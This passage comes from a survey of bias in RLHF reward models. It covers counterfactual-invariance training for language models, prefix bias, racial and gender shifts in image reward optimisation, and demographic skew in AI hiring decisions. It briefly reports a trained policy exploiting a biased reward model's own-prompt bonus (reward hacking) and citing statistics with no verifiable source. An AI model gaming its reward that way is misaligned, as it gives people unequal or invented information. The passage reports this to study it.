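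Other cases do involve errors that different data could correct. If the 30% group makes up half of the eventual users, the annotators don't represent those users, and reweighting the comparisons would reduce the reward gap to zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors lead to a policy that follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". Results with MaxMin-RLHF suggest that extra comparisons from a small group also help if the developer trains a separate reward model for that group.

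Recording who made each choice would let the developer tell a divided population from one in which everyone is unsure. Asking people how much an answer matters to them would give some evidence about average welfare, though they might exaggerate. Even with this information, the developer would have to decide how to weigh one group's loss against another's gain. Fairness constraints involve the same decision, since a single reward can predict both groups in the example equally well only if it scores A and B the same.

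## When optimisation enlarges differences between demographic groups

Two people who ask how to save money usually want the same advice, whatever their race or gender. If a model advises them differently, disagreement between annotators is unlikely to be the reason. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They found that a policy treated the groups almost alike at first, but training it with an ordinary reward model made its answers depend more on the race or gender mentioned in the prompt.

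### The experiment

The prompts come in counterfactual pairs, such as a request for mortgage advice from a man and the same request from a woman. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs from four public collections that include everyday requests and health questions. Of these, 1,636 vary race (Black or white) and 946 vary gender (female or male). One language model wrote both versions of each prompt, and another labelled each pair by whether the demographic detail should affect the answer. The main experiment used only the 1,737 "invariant" pairs, where the detail should not affect the answer.

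The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never refer to a person, so this stage would teach it as little as possible about demographic groups. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 16 responses per prompt and a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). The reward came from Skywork Qwen 8B, one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. Each run used three quarters of the pairs for training and the rest for testing.

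### A constant that cancels and a bonus that doesn't

Before the reinforcement learning, Demir and colleagues tested the reward model on responses from the starting model, keeping only those that contained no racial or gendered words. The reward model scored identical responses higher under white and male prompts.

| Score under the white or male prompt minus score under the Black or female prompt | Race | Gender |
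|---|---|---|
| All responses | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Responses written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Responses written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

About 69% of comparisons favoured the white prompt and 74% favoured the male prompt. These differences have two components. Write c for a constant advantage of the white prompt, and b for a bonus that a response earns under the prompt it was written for. The difference is then c + b for responses written for the white prompt and c − b for those written for the Black prompt, which gives

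c = (0.331 + 0.153) / 2 ≈ 0.24

b = (0.331 − 0.153) / 2 ≈ 0.09.

For gender, c is about 0.23 and b about 0.15.

GRPO cancels the constant but not the bonus. When the policy answers a woman, some of its 16 responses will be closer to what it typically writes for women and others closer to what it typically writes for men. The reward model scores the first kind higher on average, so GRPO makes them more likely. When the policy answers a man, the second kind score higher on average and become more likely.

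Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a bonus of 0.15 corresponds to a preference of only 54 to 46. But in the exact solution of the RLHF objective, it multiplies the odds of a tailored response by more than 4 at β = 0.1. Demir and colleagues used a much weaker penalty, which would make the multiplier larger. Their test may understate the bonus because it left out every response that mentions race or gender, where tailoring is likely to be most obvious.

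### What plain GRPO did

GRPO raised the reward on held-out prompts without demographic details, which Demir and colleagues take as a sign that the policy became more helpful. They measured the gain with the same reward model they trained against, so some of it could be ordinary reward hacking. Several of the published answers cite precise statistics without a verifiable source, for example that 80% of visitors under 12 enjoy a certain Disneyland ride.

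On three measures of equal treatment, plain GRPO did worst of all the methods they compared:

- DiscrimEval asks for yes-or-no decisions in 70 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan, and varies the person's race and gender. The gap between groups is the difference in the log odds of "yes". A gap of 0.5 would turn a 50% chance of approval into 62%. Plain GRPO ended with the largest gap.
- Difference Awareness is a multiple-choice test in which some questions call for equal treatment and others for recognising a real difference, such as one in law. On the equal-treatment questions, plain GRPO ended with the lowest accuracy.
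- Three language models graded open-ended answers on whether the advice would stay the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same ability, whether the tone was neutral, and whether it avoided unrequested comments on race or gender. Plain GRPO lowered all four scores.

The published answers show what the graders objected to. When asked how to help a white grandmother choose a plan under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, the policy gave general advice. For a Black grandmother, it recommended "culturally competent" support, warned of disparities in care and suggested searching for a Black Medicare navigator. When asked how female chefs train, the policy added that women excel at plant-based cuisine. Much of the tailoring is well-meaning, and some of it might be useful, but it gives people different information to the same question.

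The graders' scores are noisy. Each grader saw one answer at a time and had to imagine how it would change for the other group. The three agreed exactly in 81% of cases, but most answers scored near the top of the scale, and agreement beyond chance was only fair (a weighted kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect). Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise but does not remove any bias the graders share.

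BBQ, the benchmark that Choi and colleagues used to evaluate their fairness constraints, didn't detect the problem. On BBQ, the policy trained with plain GRPO was more accurate and relied less on stereotypes than the starting model. A developer who tested only with BBQ would have concluded that training had made the model fairer.

Demir and colleagues also checked whether the policy had learned to collect the bonus. Under each prompt, they compared the scores of answers written for that group with those of answers written for the other group, after swapping words such as "he" and "she". At the start, the two sets of scores were nearly the same. After plain GRPO, each group's own answers scored higher. The reward model was biased from the beginning, but the policy exploited the bias only after optimisation.

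### Four remedies

Each remedy adds a comparison between the two prompts in a pair, which GRPO lacks. The prompts are x and x′, and y and y′ are responses to them. The rule τ swaps only the demographic words in a response, so "She can call her doctor" becomes "He can call his doctor".

**Response Matching** compares the words themselves, adding a penalty to the GRPO loss whenever the policy's next-word probabilities differ between the two prompts, given the same text so far. This also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" instead of "she". It can also fail to prevent harmful ones, because small differences in probability at each word can add up to a different answer. For example, a policy trained this way listed expertise in gender and inclusion among the duties of a female change management executive, but not those of a male one.

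**Reward Symmetrization** scores each response under both prompts and averages the results:

reward of y = ½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

Averaging lowers the reward of a response that scores well only under its own prompt, but it doesn't penalise unequal scores as such. A response that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it gets a higher reward than one that scores 5 under both.

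**Reward Expectation Matching** pushes the average rewards under the two prompts together by minimising

½ (average of r(x, y) − average of r(x′, y′))².

In practice, it adjusts the reward of every response:

training reward = standardised reward − α · gap · (reward − average reward of the other responses to the prompt).

The gap is the average reward under this prompt minus the average under the other prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. If answers to the male prompt get higher rewards on average, the correction lowers the training reward for the best answers to that prompt and raises it for the best answers to the female prompt.

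**Transformed Reward Expectation Matching** makes the comparison under one prompt at a time. It minimises

½ (average of r(x, y) − average of r(x, τ(y′)))² + ½ (average of r(x′, y′) − average of r(x′, τ(y)))².

The first part tests whether, under the male prompt, answers written for the man score as well as answers written for the woman and reworded to refer to a man. The second part makes the same comparison under the female prompt.

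### Why the comparison needs a single prompt

The average rewards in the table below are invented, but the differences between them are close to those that Demir and colleagues measured for gender.

| | Scored under the male prompt | Scored under the female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written for the man | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Answers written for the woman | 5.2 | 5.1 |

Reward Expectation Matching compares 5.4 with 5.1. If training succeeded and the policy gave both people the woman's answers, the method would compare 5.2 with 5.1. If both got the man's answers, it would compare 5.4 with 5.0. In either case it would still find a gap and keep pushing the man's answers towards lower scores and the woman's towards higher ones, although the answers were already the same. This happens because the method compares scores from different prompts, so the constant that GRPO cancels remains in the comparison.

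The transformed version compares 5.4 with 5.2 and 5.1 with 5.0. Each comparison stays within one column, so the constant cancels, and both gaps disappear when the two people receive the same answers. Quite different answers can also produce no gap if they earn the same average reward, so the method detects differences between answers only when the reward model scores them differently.

Reward Symmetrization also removes the own-prompt bonus. In the table, the man's answers average 5.2 and the woman's 5.15, whichever prompt the policy is answering. However, the policy trained with this method wrote whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary on gender and race. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts.

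Even a symmetrical reward can widen a difference that the policy already has. Suppose the starting model comments on gender in 10% of its answers to women and 1% of its answers to men, and rewarding such comments multiplies their odds by 50 for both groups. The rates become 85% and 34%, and the gap grows from 9 percentage points to 51. This may partly explain why the policy trained with Reward Symmetrization told a woman, but not a man, that a fixed-rate mortgage was the safer choice because of lower incomes and career breaks.

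### How well the remedies worked

All four remedies reached about the same held-out reward as plain GRPO, so by that measure they reduced helpfulness very little. The graders scored the transformed version highest. Its pair of answers to the question about the grandmother and Medicare scored 95 out of 100, compared with 47 under plain GRPO. Its remaining faults were mostly disclaimers and comments, such as a note that chefs of any gender follow the same path, rather than differences in the advice.

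Response Matching did well on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended answers. Its penalty acts on the next word, which is enough when the answer is a single word, but a long answer can drift at many points.

The DiscrimEval gap grew during reinforcement learning under every remedy, though more slowly than under plain GRPO. With the transformed version, answers written for a group still outscored the other group's answers to the same prompt by 0.41 to 0.97 points, depending on the group. A stronger correction reduced the DiscrimEval gap further but also lowered the reward, the accuracy on equal-treatment questions and the graders' scores. Demir and colleagues chose the correction strength (α = 0.1) that the graders scored highest, which gives the method a slight advantage in the comparison.

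The starting model is a demanding baseline because it was even-handed partly through being unhelpful, and a model that gives everyone the same poor answer is perfectly invariant. Plain GRPO is the more relevant comparison for a developer who intends to use reinforcement learning, and the transformed version clearly improved on it. However, the evidence comes from one small policy and one reward model, and the word-swapping rule can't handle names, which often reveal gender or ethnicity when the prompt doesn't state them.

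### When a demographic detail should matter

Training for equal answers makes sense only where answers ought to be equal. Demir and colleagues worked out a labelling policy with domain experts and had a language model apply it. It has three labels:

| Label | Pairs | What the answer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give both people the same substance and tone | Cooking instructions |
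| Dependent | 379 | Use the demographic detail | A list of notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A pair counted as dependent if the detail changed a medical risk, the answer had to name different people, the request concerned a resource that differs between groups, or one version was factually impossible. The labelling model had to cite the specific content that should differ. Positively framed requests counted as invariant by default.

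People could reasonably disagree with some of these decisions. A Black user who asks about saving money might welcome a pointer to Black-led financial organisations, or might resent the assumption. Under the invariant label, the pointer counts as a fault, and training removes it. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels rest on contestable value judgements. They plan to release the prompt pairs but not the grading rubrics, to avoid presenting their own view as the correct one. Sandoval and colleagues surveyed speakers of African American Language, who wanted to choose when a model adapts to them. A fixed label for each prompt cannot offer that choice.

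The disputed cases affected the results less than one might expect. In a further experiment, Demir and colleagues also trained on dependent pairs and on prompts without demographic details, and applied a remedy only to the invariant pairs. They graded the agnostic pairs by both the standard for invariant answers and the standard for dependent ones. The policies trained with a remedy scored higher than plain GRPO under both standards.

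This mixed training also tested whether the remedies make a policy ignore relevant details. The graders' scores for dependent answers fell under plain GRPO but stayed close to their starting level under the two remedies tested, Reward Symmetrization and the transformed version. However, the transformed version did worse than plain GRPO on Difference Awareness questions that require treating groups differently. The advantage on DiscrimEval also disappeared, and all three methods ended with the same gap. Selective training seems to help with open-ended answers, but its effect on yes-or-no decisions is doubtful.

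### Prefix bias

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, had already found that reward models react to statements of identity. They trained reward models on public preference data, put a short sentence such as "I am a woman." in front of a response, and measured how often the models preferred the response with one prefix to the same response with another. An unbiased model would prefer each prefix half the time. Demir and colleagues varied the prompt instead.

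One 7-billion-parameter reward model, built on Llama 2, was trained on data from a Reddit legal advice forum, with upvotes serving as preferences. It scored the response beginning "I am a woman." higher than the same response without a prefix in 98.8% of cases, and higher than the one beginning "I am a man." in about 90%. The prefix could also outweigh the quality of the advice. When Kumar and colleagues added "I am a woman." to the worse of two answers and nothing to the better one, accuracy dropped from 79% to 61%. With "I am black." it dropped by 15 percentage points.

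The direction of the bias depended on the training data. After training on four Reddit forums, reward models favoured "woman" over "man", tended to favour "black" over "hispanic" and "white", and ranked no prefix lowest. After training on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written responses, they preferred no prefix to either gender, and "white" generally beat "black". The base models started with different preferences, but these converged after training on the same comparisons. The data therefore seem to be the main source of prefix bias, whereas the preferences for "freedom" or "love" that Christian and colleagues studied partly survived training.

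Kumar and colleagues' remedy is data augmentation. They added three copies of every comparison to the training data, each with the original label and a random pair of prefixes on the two responses. A prefix then appears about as often on the better response as on the worse one, so it no longer helps predict the choice. The effect of prefixes on accuracy fell sharply, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Training with race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less than training with gender prefixes did.

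These prefixes are artificial, since a model rarely begins an answer by stating its gender, and Kumar and colleagues did not train a policy. But a variant of their remedy could address the own-prompt bonus. A developer could put the demographic detail in the prompt and train on each comparison twice, once with "I am a woman" and once with "I am a man", keeping the preference label the same. The reward model would then learn the same score difference between two answers whichever gender the prompt states. This should be limited to prompts where the detail is irrelevant, so it needs the same contested labels of relevance. Neither study tested it.

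### Image reward models

With images, a prompt can leave race and gender open, and the reward model's preferences then affect who appears in the picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this with a method that keeps the image generator fixed and optimises its input. An image generator turns random noise and a prompt into a picture. Write G(ε, p) for the picture that noise ε and prompt p produce, and R for the reward model. The method looks for

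the noise ε that maximises R(G(ε, p), p).

It starts from one noise input and adjusts it in 100 small steps, each of which raises the score.

To test whether optimisation changes the person shown, the researchers started with images of varied people, generated from neutral prompts such as "photo of a doctor". They searched for noise inputs that produced, for example, a Black woman from that prompt, and then optimised the image for each reward model. They classified race and gender before and after optimisation by using CLIP to find which group of photographs in the Chicago Face Database the image most resembled. The people in those photographs had reported their own race and gender.

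The table shows how often images of people classified as Asian, Black or Latino turned into images of people classified as White.

| Reward model | Became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Images of White people almost always remained images of White people. More than 39% of images of women also became images of men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

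The reward models probably caused much of this shift, though part of it could come from the generator. If a generator usually draws a White doctor, noise that yields a Black doctor is unusual, and any change to it might bring back the default. That would happen whether the optimisation raised or lowered the score. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the score, non-White people mostly kept their race, and with HPS and ImageReward more images came to show Black people. The exact percentages are less certain, because the classification relies on CLIP, which is itself one of the reward models tested and the starting point for HPS.

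In another test, the prompts did state gender and sometimes race, and described full-body photos of people in ordinary situations, such as riding a bike, with no mention of sexual content or exposed skin. Optimising for PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between generated images, raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable by 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. The proportion of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

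Scores for matched images help explain why optimisation changed the race of the people shown. HPS and ImageReward gave higher scores to images of White people even when the prompt was unflattering, such as a photo of a dishonest person. The higher scores therefore don't depend on associating White people with good qualities, and optimisation for almost any prompt would favour images of White people. Both models scored images of Asian people lowest.

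When a prompt named an occupation, the reward models tended to score men higher in jobs that mostly men do in the US, and women higher in jobs that mostly women do. Men also scored higher in a considerable number of mostly female occupations, but women never scored higher in mostly male ones. Uniforms and workplaces in the picture weakened the effect. Some of the matched images also differ in details such as earrings or facial hair, but the ranking by race was consistent across three collections of matched images.

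Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised individual images from fast, one-step generators and did not train a generator on the rewards. Training one could produce a smaller shift, especially with a KL penalty, or a larger one that affects every image.

### Which groups benefit

In the image results, optimisation favoured White people and men, but language models that make decisions about people often show the opposite bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for hidden biases in decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. In their automated method, a language model reads a few applications and suggests details that might affect the decision. For each detail, it then edits each application to produce one version with the detail and one without. The method reports a bias if the decisions differ significantly between versions and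 the model under test seldom mentions the detail in its written reasoning.

Across six models, all 22 gender biases that the method detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The effects were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. There are fewer separate findings than these counts suggest, because the method often tested one bias in several wordings. For example, three of the gender biases are GPT-4.1 favouring women in hiring.

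Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, so that models trained to avoid harming disadvantaged groups now favour them. They haven't tested this, but they say researchers could compare models before and after post-training or vary the job in the hiring task. Their task covered only software engineering, so it can't show whether women would also have an advantage in stereotypically female occupations.

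In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten matched pairs of models, before and after post-training, on candidates for 177 occupations. Post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

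Post-training also raised the weight on education, skills and experience by 235% to 352%. These qualifications had barely affected the pretrained models' choices. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the advantages for female and Black applicants grew by only about 10% to 50%, and the disability penalty shrank. Most of the change may therefore come from the models' choices depending more on everything in an application. The remaining growth is consistent with overcorrection. But post-training combines several stages, including fine-tuning on example responses, so the comparison can't show how much a reward model contributed.

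Other audits mostly agree on the direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points and male names by 1.9. Every later model showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, and every later model tested for gender showed no significant gap or favoured female names. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo alone is weak evidence about its whole generation of models. In a Japanese test, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that four of five models scored female candidates significantly higher than otherwise identical male ones.

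The Skywork reward model's higher scores under white and male prompts are consistent with these results. Most of that difference is the constant, which doesn't affect the policy. The own-prompt bonus favours tailoring to both groups without making either one more likely to get a job or a loan. Demir and colleagues discuss the size of the DiscrimEval gap but not which group it favoured.

The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same education, skills and work history. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3% on average. Part of this gap came from differences in how the versions described the candidate, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for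 women. When Keita and colleagues kept the descriptions identical and varied only the name, title and pronouns, three of four models still estimated higher salaries for men when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. A model could therefore favour women when choosing whom to interview and still suggest lower pay for them.
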